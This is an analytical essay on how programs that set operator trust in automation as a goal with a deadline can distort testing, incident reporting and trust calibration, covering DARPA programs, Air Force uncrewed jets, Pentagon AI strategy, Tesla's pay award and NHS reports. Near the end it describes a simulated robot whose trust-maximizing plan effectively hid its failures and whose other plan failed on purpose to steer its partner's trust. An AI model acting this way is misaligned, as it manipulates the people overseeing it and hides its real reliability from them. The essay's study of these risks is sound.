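# Setting Operator Trust as a Program Goal with a Deadline: Effects on Testing, Incident Reporting and Calibration

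## Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust in automation is a subject in human factors research, the branch of engineering and psychology that studies how people work with machines. The research developed around autopilots and process plants, where operators supervise controllers they cannot fully understand, and now also covers driver assistance, military drones and software that reads medical scans. Organizations that field such systems want people to trust them, because an expensive system that nobody uses is a waste. Some make trust an explicit aim with a measure, a date or a reward attached, called a trust target here. The worry is that the date may arrive before the system performs well enough to warrant the trust. Judging whether that happens first requires distinguishing several things that people call "trust" in everyday speech.

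### What the words mean

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), gives the field's usual definition of trust. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable if things go wrong. The vulnerability condition is easy to forget. Someone who only watches a demonstration has nothing at stake, so any confidence they gain from it isn't yet trust in this sense.

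Reliance is what a person does with the machine's output, whether accepting, checking or overriding it. Lee and See borrow a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behavior only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a controller may have no time to engage it, and one who distrusts it may use it anyway because the workload leaves no alternative. Soldiers also use equipment because their officers order them to, so a rise in hours of use doesn't show a rise in trust.

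Trustworthiness is how well a system actually performs in stated conditions. The conditions belong in the definition because bad weather or poor maintenance can degrade a machine that did well on the test range. Military developers tend to blur the distinction between trustworthiness and trust. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, reviewed US defense research and found the word "trust" in only 18 of 789 research components on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI. Developers mostly try to "build trust into the system" instead, by making it more transparent, explainable and reliable. Engineers can build in reliability, but trust is the operator's attitude and may not follow from it.

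Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, quotes Karen Jones's view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, meaning things with a will. It makes sense to feel betrayed by a friend who promises to bring lunch and doesn't, but nobody feels betrayed by a chair. Lee and See agree that automation has no intentions, but they write that it embodies those of its designers. A pilot's trust in flight software is then partly trust in the people who wrote, tested and approved it, and whether it is warranted depends on how honest those people were about the test results.

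### Too much and too little

When operators' trust in automation doesn't match its performance, the mismatch tends to show in their behavior. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" for overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring or poor decisions, and "disuse" for the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. It drifted off course for at least 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse is the organization's fault rather than the operator's, and it can promote both misuse and disuse. A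 trust target that pushed people to use an unready system would be a form of abuse.

Disuse can be reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rarely the condition they want to detect occurs. Suppose a fault is present on one flight in a thousand, and a warning light catches every fault but also comes on during 1% of healthy flights. Over a thousand flights, crews see about eleven warnings, ten of them false. A crew that discounts the light has correctly learned that most of its warnings are false. A manager who responds by ordering a course to build confidence has misdiagnosed the problem as undertrust.

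Researchers distinguish two kinds of misuse. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works, and automation bias is following a machine's advice in place of other available evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and practice or training does not remove them. The studies that Lee and See review also show the effect of competing tasks. People who had several jobs to do missed failures of highly reliable automation, while people whose only job was to watch it caught almost all of them.

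People who are inclined to trust automation are not necessarily worse at catching its failures. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The result surprised the field, but it comes from one condition of one study. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people inclined to trust may also be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

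### The average and the pattern

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust), and falls short of it below the diagonal (undertrust, which they call distrust).

Trust should match a system's reliability in each situation, not just on average. Suppose a driver makes a hundred trips with a navigation app. Eighty are in town, where the app picks a good route 79 times. Twenty are in the countryside, where its maps are old and it picks a good route 11 times. The driver estimates that the app is right nine times in ten, which is exactly its overall success rate. But she expects that rate everywhere, so she expects two bad routes in the countryside and gets nine, and expects eight in town and gets one. Raising or lowering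 her trust across the board wouldn't help. If she trusted the app more, she would question it even less in the countryside, and if she trusted it less, she would second-guess it in town, where it is nearly always right.

She lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in the system's capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the particular function in use and changes with the situation. They consider both especially important when performance depends heavily on context, as it does for most vehicles and aircraft.

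Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned much the same split into a measure. They compare three scores. $R$ is the score of an ideally rational person who chooses, case by case, between the AI's recommendation and a human's. $R^m$ is the score of a rational person who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but picks the best occasions for it. $B$ is the real person's score. With $\Delta$ as a common scaling factor:

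$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

Suppose the driver's own sense of direction gives a good route on 70% of trips, wherever she is. Her best policy is to follow the app in town and herself in the country, for 79 + 14 = 93 good routes. Instead, she follows the app on the same number of trips, 80, but at the same rate in town and country, and gets about 86. Her reliance loss is zero, because she uses the app as often as she should. She loses all seven routes because she doesn't distinguish between the two settings. Neither a questionnaire about average trust nor a log of how often she switched the app on would detect this failure.

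A deadline also does not make operators' trust adjust faster. Models of operators' behavior that Lee and See review suggest that a fault does most of its damage to trust immediately, with a residual effect that fades over time, and that trust recovers gradually. For a while after a software update, operators may therefore base their trust (or distrust) on the previous version.

### Whether more trust is a sensible aim

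The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for years that the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust" rather than simply more trust (O'Neill 2013, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*). She starts from everyday life, where someone asked whether they trust schoolteachers could sensibly reply "to do what?", because they might trust a particular teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus. Polls about trust in general don't capture this distinction, or whether the trust is deserved. Trusting people who don't deserve it hurts those who give the trust, as it did the investors defrauded by Bernard Madoff.

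O'Neill also argues that an institution cannot rebuild trust, because trust is for other people to give. It can be trustworthy and offer evidence of this that outsiders can use. People's attitudes can stop matching the evidence without anyone noticing. In an earlier lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill (2009) remarked that misplaced trust is valuable mainly to those who set out to deceive others. Elsewhere she observes that information about people's attitudes is useful to anyone who wants to influence them, but of little help to those deciding whom to trust. This is a problem for a trust target that an organization measures by survey, because the organization can meet the target whether or not the system has improved.

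O'Neill was talking about people and institutions, so her argument needs some adjusting for machines. She judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability. Honesty has no obvious meaning for a flight controller, so that test applies instead to whoever reports on the controller's performance. With this change, her argument seems to carry over. Lee and See give the same advice from an engineering perspective: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

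Her premise that nobody can obtain trust by direct methods looks too strong, though. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms had made people slower to respond to warnings, and gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect, even though the alarms were as unreliable as before. So an organization can change how much people rely on a system, and probably how much they trust it, without changing how trustworthy it is. If anything, this strengthens her case against aiming at trust itself.

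The best reply to O'Neill is that undertrust also does harm. She herself mentions parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted that operators often under-use automated aids as well as relying on them too heavily. Lee and See cite a study whose participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behavior and performed exactly as well as they did. Undertrust can also perpetuate itself, because people don't use a system they distrust and so learn little about what it can do. They can go on distrusting a system that was unreliable at first even after engineers have fixed it. In such cases raising trust improves calibration, and a deadline may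 get people to try the system.

The reply is right, but it needs qualifications that a target such as "Operators will trust the system by September" leaves out. Someone must first have measured the system's performance in the conditions of use and found that operators trust it less than that performance warrants. Operators should then be encouraged to trust the system more only in those conditions, and only until their trust matches its performance. If testing reveals a new kind of failure, they should be encouraged to trust it less. Excessive trust can also sustain itself. Lee and See point out that people tend to monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

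### Whose trust

The reply works best for operators, who can intervene and can learn from practice where the system does well and where it does badly. A passenger runs the same risk but has no controls, so vigilance doesn't help her. Her only real decision is whether to get in, and she usually makes it on second-hand evidence. Driver assistance steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise at all times. It is a difficult case because the driver is an operator who can easily come to feel like a passenger.

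Commanders mostly decide where to send a machine and with whom, and leave others to handle it. They therefore need what Lee and See call meta trust, which is trust that other people's trust in the automation is appropriate. In *Trusting machine intelligence* (2023), Mayer, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes military trust as layered. Troops who work alongside autonomous vehicles already have to trust AI to process sensor data, and a commander who takes advice from planning software adds another layer on top. Mayer expects the risks of badly calibrated trust to grow with each layer. The commander would also find it hard to notice an error in the bottom layer.

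An executive who sets the release date works largely from summaries and gains if the project finishes on time. O'Neill's argument applies almost without qualification to regulators. A regulator's job is to withhold approval until the evidence is good enough, so a developer who tries to raise a regulator's trust by any means other than better evidence is trying to defeat the purpose of having a regulator. Members of the public may never encounter the system, and their trust is the kind that polls measure.

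Initial trust varies even among people in the same role. CSET notes that military services, individual units and allied countries differ in their attitudes to technology. A campaign to raise trust could therefore correct undertrust in one unit and create overtrust in another.

### What the evidence has to settle

The case against trust targets depends on whether pressure to establish trust distorts testing, incident reporting and operators' beliefs. The pressure might distort testing by, for instance, leading a program to drop hard conditions or treat a demonstration as a test. O'Neill's lecture offers a parallel from schools, where an assessment system created incentives so powerful that it damaged the education it was meant to measure. The pressure might also distort incident reporting, because whoever logs a failure appears to be undermining confidence in the system. Finally, it might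 lead operators to expect more of the machine than its record supports.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't imply answering yes to the others. Testers might cut corners while operators, who see the machine every day, stay properly wary of it. Overtrust also has many other causes, including heavy workload and a long run without failures. The crews of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 may well have trusted their system too much, but this is evidence against trust targets only if someone can trace that trust to pressure to establish it.

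## What programs have promised about trust, and by when

An organization's own plans can show whether it put anyone under pressure to establish trust, but not how that pressure affected operators or testing. The table shows, for six programs, whether the organization names trust as an aim, whether anyone measures it, whether the aim has a deadline, and whether anyone gains when measured trust rises.

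| Program | Is trust an aim? | What is the measure? | By when? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Evolution (US, 2019): AI that flies fighters | Yes | Pilots' trust | Flights of full-scale aircraft in 2023 | Research contractors |
| In the Moment (US, 2022): AI that sorts casualties | Yes | How often medical staff would delegate to it | Month 19 | Contractors whose results earn them a second phase |
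| Collaborative Combat Aircraft (US, panel of 2026): uncrewed jets | Yes | None named | When the aircraft are ready to field | Contractors who act on operators' feedback |
| Department of War AI strategy (US, 2026) | No | Usage and effect on missions | First demonstrations within six months | Projects with good figures |
| Tesla chief executive's pay award (2025) | No | Active subscriptions | Within ten years | The chief executive |
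| NHS reports on confidence in AI (England, 2022) | Only "appropriate" confidence | None | No date | Nobody |

Only In the Moment set a numerical goal for trust and a date for reaching it. The officers in charge of Collaborative Combat Aircraft promised trust by the time the aircraft are ready to field, but gave no number or calendar date. The AI strategy and the Tesla award attach dates and rewards only to use, though widespread use requires some trust unless it is mandatory. Air Combat Evolution announced dates only for aircraft, and the NHS reports set no target.

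### A number and a date

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, opened the In the Moment program in March 2022. DARPA wanted software that could decide which casualties to treat first (triage) without human supervision. The call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. In Lee and See's framework, such willingness is an intention, which is one step closer to reliance than an attitude.

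To measure trust, DARPA proposed a blind comparison. Triage professionals would review how several decision-makers had responded to the same scenarios, without knowing which were software, and choose whom to delegate to. One decision-maker would be software tuned to resemble trusted human experts in traits such as appetite for risk. Another would be a baseline, possibly the same software with those traits switched off, and an experienced human would serve as a control. In the first phase, DARPA wanted the professionals to prefer the tuned software to the baseline 60% of the time. The second-phase goal was 85% in the table of metrics but 80% in the text. DARPA called all the figures preliminary.

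The first phase was to last 24 months. The evaluators were to finish by month 19 so that DARPA could decide at about month 21 which teams would continue. The decision depended on results and available money, so a contractor whose software failed to earn people's trust risked losing its place. In the Moment therefore meets all four tests.

DARPA sensibly barred contractors from both building the software and running the evaluation. It also kept the professionals from knowing whose responses they were reading, so a contractor couldn't raise its score with a slick demonstration. These precautions make the target much harder to game than a survey asking pilots whether they trust their aircraft. But the contractors who built the tuned software would also supply the baseline, and a poor baseline makes 60% easier to reach.

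The figure is also weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because someone with no preference would pick the tuned software half the time. Someone who would never leave a patient to either program can still prefer one of them, so DARPA could have reached its goal with professionals who distrusted both.

A bigger problem is that a preference doesn't show whether the software makes good decisions. A medic who tends to underrate internal bleeding might willingly delegate to software that underrates it too. DARPA left decision quality out because, in the cases it cared about, experts disagree and no right answer exists. It argued that trust therefore can't be based on accuracy and should be based on resemblance to trusted people instead. This seems reasonable for choices that depend on values, such as whether to spend scarce supplies on one badly wounded soldier or on two with better odds. But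 some triage decisions are simply wrong. The studies that DARPA cites as motivation for its percentages include work on how accurately nurses sort emergency patients, so researchers can evidently score some triage against a standard.

Another of the program's goals has a similar flaw. The contractors were to produce an alignment score, notionally from 0 to 1, for how closely the software resembled the trusted humans. DARPA wanted the score to agree with people's ratings of their trust, with an intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement) of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. A score that predicts trust would help forecast who will use the software, but it wouldn't be evidence that the trust is warranted, because DARPA wanted it to match trust ratings, not how patients fare.

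DARPA's call for proposals referred to "appropriate" trust. DARPA (2024) later said it wanted AI that people are willing to trust and would "not be foolish" to trust. The second condition is about calibration, but the delegation goal covers only the first, willingness to trust.

The contractors have reported success in the terms that DARPA set. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a summary by one of the software developers, lists "higher trust ratings" among the results of the first phase. McVay's *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* presents results under the headings "Alignment Predicts Trust" and "Multi-attribute alignment predicts delegation." If these results hold up, tuning software to resemble people makes them more willing to hand decisions to it, but that doesn't establish that they should be more willing. The stakes were low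 because this was basic research and no casualty's treatment depended on the score.

### Trust in time for fielding

DARPA had already made trust the goal of a fighter aircraft program, Air Combat Evolution, which it launched in 2019 to automate dogfights, or close-range air combat. DARPA expected dogfights to be rare in future wars. *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the launch announcement, explains that automating them was mostly a way to give pilots confidence that AI can handle a demanding fight. Pilots could then leave the maneuvering to software and command a group of uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit.

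*ACE*, DARPA's web page for the program, promises methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust in combat autonomy performance." Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because a pilot who trusts the software too much needs to trust it less. DARPA's notice to bidders, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019), mentions only an increase, saying that the program "will increase warfighter trust in combat autonomy." Yet by DARPA's own account, no AI at the time could beat a human pilot in a real jet, so pilots who didn't trust one were right. The aim is defensible because DARPA also planned to improve the software's performance, which it listed first among the program's challenges.

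DARPA (2020) planned to move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-scale aircraft in 2023. The program reached the last stage slightly early, with AI agents controlling a modified F-16 in December 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*. Meanwhile, a contractor, SoarTech, worked on modeling and measuring pilots' trust, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* (2021).

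The program manager, Dan Javorsek, added the condition that the mock fights would become harder and more realistic only after human pilots were confident that the software was trustworthy in simpler ones. In principle this is a good safeguard, because the pilots' distrust can hold up the schedule. How well it works depends on how free the pilots feel to say that they aren't confident, and setting a date for the next phase makes that harder to say.

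The US Air Force now faces the same issue with Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that it means to fly in combat alongside crewed fighters. Three officers discussed them in February 2026 at a symposium of the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), which published the transcript as *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit works out how to use the aircraft, wanted combat units to have the capability in two to three years instead of the usual 10 to 15. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the purchasing, expected to choose the companies for production by the end of 2026.

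Brigadier General David Epperson said that trust comes from "sets and reps," meaning repetition, and that the Air Force was working to build it "by the time that we are ready to field" the aircraft. He contrasted this with fielding the aircraft first and developing trust afterwards. Of those two options, he is surely right to prefer building trust first, because a pilot who has seen the aircraft make mistakes in an exercise is better prepared than one who first sees them in combat.

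The officers didn't say what would happen if the pilots weren't persuaded in time. "Ready to field" might include the pilots' trust, so that slow progress would delay fielding. Or production schedules might set the fielding date whether or not the pilots were persuaded. Helfrich was proud that his team had met or beaten every commitment it had made, so a delay caused by wary pilots would probably be unwelcome. That is a guess about incentives, and nothing in the discussion suggests that anyone had yet pressed a pilot to express more trust than he felt.

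Repetition gives pilots evidence about the software. Helfrich reported that it had flown the aircraft much as it did in simulation, although the team was still learning how to account for wind. But the evidence applies to the conditions and the software version that the pilots have practiced with. Epperson expected the mission software to change "quite a bit" before fielding. Jensen hoped eventually to send a complaint to the developer after a flight and get the fix the next morning. The day before the panel, one aircraft had switched from one company's mission software to another's in mid-flight. The Air Force had not yet chosen its suppliers, so some pilots may have been building trust in software that they will never use in combat.

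Some of that trust should carry over, because the Air Force keeps the software that flies the aircraft safely separate from the software that carries out missions. An update to tactics needn't affect whether the jet stays at its assigned altitude. Jensen gave the example of a strike force of 150 aircraft, whose crews all need to trust the uncrewed jets to stay in their own block of airspace. This is trust to do one particular thing, which is the kind O'Neill thinks people should ask about, and testers can check directly whether the jets do it.

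Helfrich also said that the pilots, who direct the aircraft from a tablet, at first wanted to see every piece of information and control every detail. After watching the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it broader instructions. He took this as a welcome sign of trust, and it may well be one, since a pilot with less to look at can attend to the rest of the battle. But complacency also begins with people checking a system less because it usually works. Telling the two apart would require measuring how often the pilots now miss faults they would have caught before.

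None of the officers mentioned a way to measure trust or a level of trust that pilots must reach. The contracts reward software companies for acting on operators' feedback, which is a better incentive than rewarding them for operators' approval. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026), a retired general's account of the panel, calls trust "the real requirement," though engineers normally expect a requirement to come with a threshold and a test.

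### Dates and rewards for use

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, doesn't use the word "trust" in its AI strategy, a six-page memo that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026. Hegseth tells the department to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables." He names seven projects to set the pace. One gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, and another develops AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Each project's intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by July 2026, and its leaders have to report progress every month.

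The strategy also directs the department's AI office to track how much people use each system and how it affects missions. These figures will be the main basis for deciding which efforts to fund. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, advises defense contractors to expect program decisions to depend on quick delivery, frequent updates and evidence of mission impact.

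Hegseth argues for this on the grounds that military AI is a race and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding imperfectly aligned systems. He also expects the department to learn faster by giving operators the tools and collecting their feedback within days. The argument has some merit, since people who never use a system can't learn what it does badly, and a long approval process can keep bad old equipment in use as well as block bad new equipment. But it depends on operators reporting failures and on someone treating those failures as useful information rather than as an obstacle to adoption.

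Usage can rise without trust, as when a unit under orders doubles its use of an AI planning tool while its officers privately redo all the work by hand. That would waste time, but it wouldn't be overtrust. It would be more worrying if people stopped checking the tool's work because the target left them no time to. Usage would rise in both cases, but the figure for mission impact might differ between them if the people who calculate it are willing to record harm as well as benefit.

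Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. This would give operators better tools on average, but a new model may fail on different tasks from the old one, so operators would repeatedly lose the experience on which they had based their trust. For example, a user who had learned that the old model was bad at estimating fuel needs would have to find out whether the new one is too. Faster updates leave more of this relearning to people who are using the system for real work.

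Tesla's usage target has a longer deadline and a much larger personal reward. In 2025 the company adopted a pay award that lets its chief executive, Elon Musk, earn up to 12% of its voting shares over ten years. The conditions for the maximum payout include 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver assistance system, along with one million robots, one million robotaxis and a market value of $8.5 trillion, according to Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy.

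Tesla's board stated the purpose openly in a letter to shareholders, asking whether they wanted to motivate Musk to make the company "the leading provider of autonomous solutions" (Tesla, 2025). Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, called the operational goals "very ambitious" in an interview that Tesla filed with the US securities regulator. A vendor's blog post, BASENOR's *Elon's 2025 Tesla CEO Award*, puts active subscriptions at 1.28 million in the first quarter of 2026. The post is weak evidence, but if its figure is roughly right, subscriptions have to grow almost eightfold to meet the goal.

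The number of subscriptions doesn't measure trust either. Some drivers subscribe out of curiosity, some keep their hands near the wheel the whole time, and a driver who watches the road counts the same as one who watches a film. Most companies have sales targets, and few people would object to a bonus for selling more seat belts. Driver assistance is different because its safety depends partly on the buyer staying wary of it, and a wary buyer may be less inclined to keep paying.

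Musk also has reasons to avoid crashes, which put off customers and attract regulators, and he can't collect the full award unless Tesla's market value also rises enormously. Tesla may remove the need for supervision within ten years, in which case drivers would become passengers and the question would be whether the car is safe enough without them. Until then, the award gives Musk, who has the most influence over the company, a reason to want more people to use a system they have to supervise. It doesn't prove that he has acted on that reason at the expense of safety.

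### Programs that aim for calibration

Health researchers in England spotted the problem with trust targets some years ago. Nix, Onisiforou and Painter (2022), in *Understanding healthcare workers’ confidence in AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed clinicians, developers, regulators and academics for two bodies of the National Health Service (NHS), its AI Lab and Health Education England. They noticed that people often called increased trust in AI a desirable objective. They preferred to talk about confidence, because they took trust to be all or nothing, whereas confidence comes in degrees and can reasonably be low. (Most of what they call confidence would count as trust under Lee and See's definition.)

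Their framework separates a hospital's decision about whether to have confidence in a product from a clinician's decision about how much confidence to have in a particular output. A trust target combines the two. They think raising a hospital's confidence is desirable as long as it comes from establishing that the product is trustworthy, through regulation, clinical studies and, in some cases, tests of the product on the hospital's own patients. A good product can still be wrong about a particular patient, for example when its prediction contradicts strong clinical evidence or when the case is unusual. The clinician should then have little confidence in that prediction without losing confidence in the product.

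Nix and colleagues illustrate this with a chart much like Lee and See's. It plots actual confidence against appropriate confidence, with a diagonal line for the ideal. Because it shows both, readers can't treat more confidence as progress without knowing how much is appropriate. But a hospital couldn't use the chart for measurement until someone worked out the appropriate level for each kind of case, which the interviews don't provide.

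The NHS did have timetables at the time, but they forecast when technology would be ready. The report cites a survey of 240 AI products in which Health Education England estimated that just over 20% would be ready for large-scale use within 2022 and another 40% within three years. The AI Lab's stated objective was for staff to feel confident in identifying when and how to use AI. This is confidence in their own judgment, which might lead a nurse to use a product less. A second report, NHS AI Lab & Health Education England's *Developing healthcare workers’ confidence in AI* (2022), followed in September with proposals for education and training.

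The Pentagon has aimed for calibration too. According to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), its 2022 strategy for responsible AI made "Warfighter Trust" one of its tenets. The strategy aimed to make AI both "trusted and trustworthy" through education, testing, real-time monitoring and user feedback. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. The paper also describes an Army laboratory that got the job of developing standards for measuring calibrated trust in weapons that use AI. Measuring calibrated trust takes longer than counting users because it requires data on the weapon's performance as well as the soldier's opinion of it.

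An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, goes further, urging the Pentagon to make "operator-defined trust" the decisive standard for AI, above policy memos and test reports. Soldiers often know things that testers don't, and this standard would give them something like a veto over tools that don't work in the field. It would also give anyone with a deadline a reason to try to sway soldiers' opinions. The article proposes practical questions that partly guard against this, such as whether the system performs in disrupted conditions. Those questions are about trustworthiness, and a test report could help to answer them.

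It's unclear how much influence the 2022 tenet still has. Hegseth's memo lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers," and it orders the AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the new strategy.

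## How a deadline for trust could distort what operators believe

Suppose a program has promised that its pilots will trust an uncrewed aircraft by September, and in June half of them don't. The managers can improve the aircraft, but that takes time. They can also show the pilots flights that are likely to go well and discourage people from dwelling on flights that went badly. Pilots who see and hear of few failures conclude that failures are rare, so they watch the aircraft less closely and miss faults they would once have caught. A trust target could cause overtrust in this way, but only if each of these steps happens. For example, the demonstrations may not mislead pilots who realize that the flights were chosen to win their trust.

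### Choosing what to show

Under Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The pattern here is that people who have used a machine for a while tend to trust it more if it works well. As long as nobody is trying to influence their trust, it is a fair sign of the machine's quality. Once managers gain from the trust itself, they have a reason to raise it without improving the machine.

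In a paper from the 1970s, later reprinted, the psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt both the number and the process it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. When one employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. A trust target gives managers a similar reason to pick easy flights. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

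None of this requires dishonesty. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a builder remodeling a house for a homeowner who can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is. The homeowner pays him a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured timeliness. The builder divides his attention between care and timeliness, minds only the total, and will happily do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If there is no bonus, he is willing to divide that work however the homeowner likes. If there is even a small bonus, only attention to timeliness earns him more money, so he gives none to care. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care at all is worthless, so the best bonus is zero, even though the homeowner also values timeliness.

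A program with a trust target can measure pilots' trust on the due date more easily than it can measure how well engineers have looked for ways the aircraft fails. If the same engineers have to build trust and look for failures, rewarding them for trust draws them away from the search. The model doesn't fit this case exactly, because engineers and test pilots care a great deal whether an aircraft crashes, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

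Under the model, a trust deadline should do less harm when someone independent measures the aircraft's performance. Bonuses for timely completion are common in commercial construction, for example, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. Rewarding the measurable task also makes more sense when the two tasks make each other easier, as they would if engineers gained the pilots' trust mainly by finding and fixing faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. DARPA did something similar in its In the Moment program, where no contractor could both build the software and evaluate it.

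If programs showed operators as many hard conditions after setting a trust deadline as before, that would count against the idea that such deadlines lead to easy demonstrations. Managers who start with easy runs aren't necessarily hiding anything, because sensible training also starts that way. It would be much more suspicious if they planned hard runs and then dropped them as the deadline approached.

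### Losing sight of failures

Operators also learn about a system from other people's reports, which a target can distort separately. Campbell describes police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Some didn't record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crimes. During President Nixon's crackdown on crime, police under-recorded crimes and downgraded others to less serious categories. A program could similarly log a software failure as an operator's mistake.

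Campbell also expected that if officials used opinion surveys to evaluate public services, local political organizations would campaign for the answers they wanted. A commander could likewise let pilots know which answers would be welcome. The survey would then overstate the pilots' trust, but they might remain as wary as before, so a corrupted survey isn't evidence of overtrust.

*Reforms As Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) warned that a government committed in advance to the success of its reforms "cannot tolerate learning of failure." Campbell wanted officials to stress how serious the problem was instead of how certain they were of the solution. Shaver and Staines replied that reforms need conviction, and that officials who admit doubts will get a half-hearted effort. They have a point, since a squadron that expects a new aircraft to fail may not give it a fair trial. But a commander can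 insist that pilots practice with the aircraft without promising anyone what the pilots will conclude.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how a goal of maximizing trust can favor hiding failures. The researchers simulated a robot that clears a table with a human partner, who can step in and pick up an object instead. In one version, the robot had a 90% chance of failing with the wine glass. Under the plan computed to maximize trust, the robot went for the glass first, because people trust it least at the start and so are most likely to step in and never see it fail. Nobody had told the robot to conceal failures. This plan averaged −1.65 points, against −1.36 for the plan that maximized the team's score. Under the higher-scoring plan, if the partner seemed too trusting, the robot deliberately failed to pick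 up some plastic bottles so that the partner would step in when it reached for the glass. The researchers based the simulation on the behavior of online volunteers, so it shows what the goal favors, not what managers do.

An investigator could check whether a trust target suppresses reports by comparing them with the aircraft's own data recordings. If the reports matched the recordings as well after the target was set as before, the target probably hadn't suppressed any. A fall in reported failures wouldn't by itself show suppression, because the aircraft might have improved.

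### What the operator concludes

A made-up example shows how much the choice of runs can matter. A system fails in 1% of routine operations, which make up 90% of its use, and in 20% of hard ones, which make up the rest. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.029,$$

or 2.9%. In a thousand operations, it fails 9 times in routine conditions and 20 times in hard ones. An operator who has seen only routine runs infers a rate of 1%. If she assumes that the rate is the same everywhere, she underestimates the danger in hard conditions by a factor of 20.

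The operator may well see no failures in 50 routine runs, since there is a 61% chance that all of them go perfectly. Ten hard runs have an 89% chance of including at least one failure. Program managers who wanted to inform her would therefore show her more hard runs than she'd meet in normal use, but needing her trust by September would tempt them to show her fewer.

Now suppose a failure costs 100, and a check costs 2 and catches every failure. A check is worth making when the chance of failure is above 2%.

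| What the operator does | Mean cost per operation | Operations left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 2.9 | 100% |
| Always checks | 2.0 | None |
| Checks only hard cases | 1.1 | 90% |

The operator who believes the rate is 1% never checks. She expects to lose 1 per operation but loses 2.9. An operator who knows the true average, but not which conditions are hard, checks everything and loses 2.0.

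Next, suppose that only half of all failures get reported. The average rate now appears to be 1.45%, so the operator who goes by the average stops checking, and her loss rises from 2.0 to 2.9. She would stop even if just under a third of the failures went unreported. An operator who counts hard cases separately sees a failure rate of 10% on them and 0.5% on the rest, so she still checks the hard cases and still loses only 1.1. She would stop only if nine in ten hard-case failures went unreported. Knowing where a system fails therefore gives operators some protection against incomplete reporting too.

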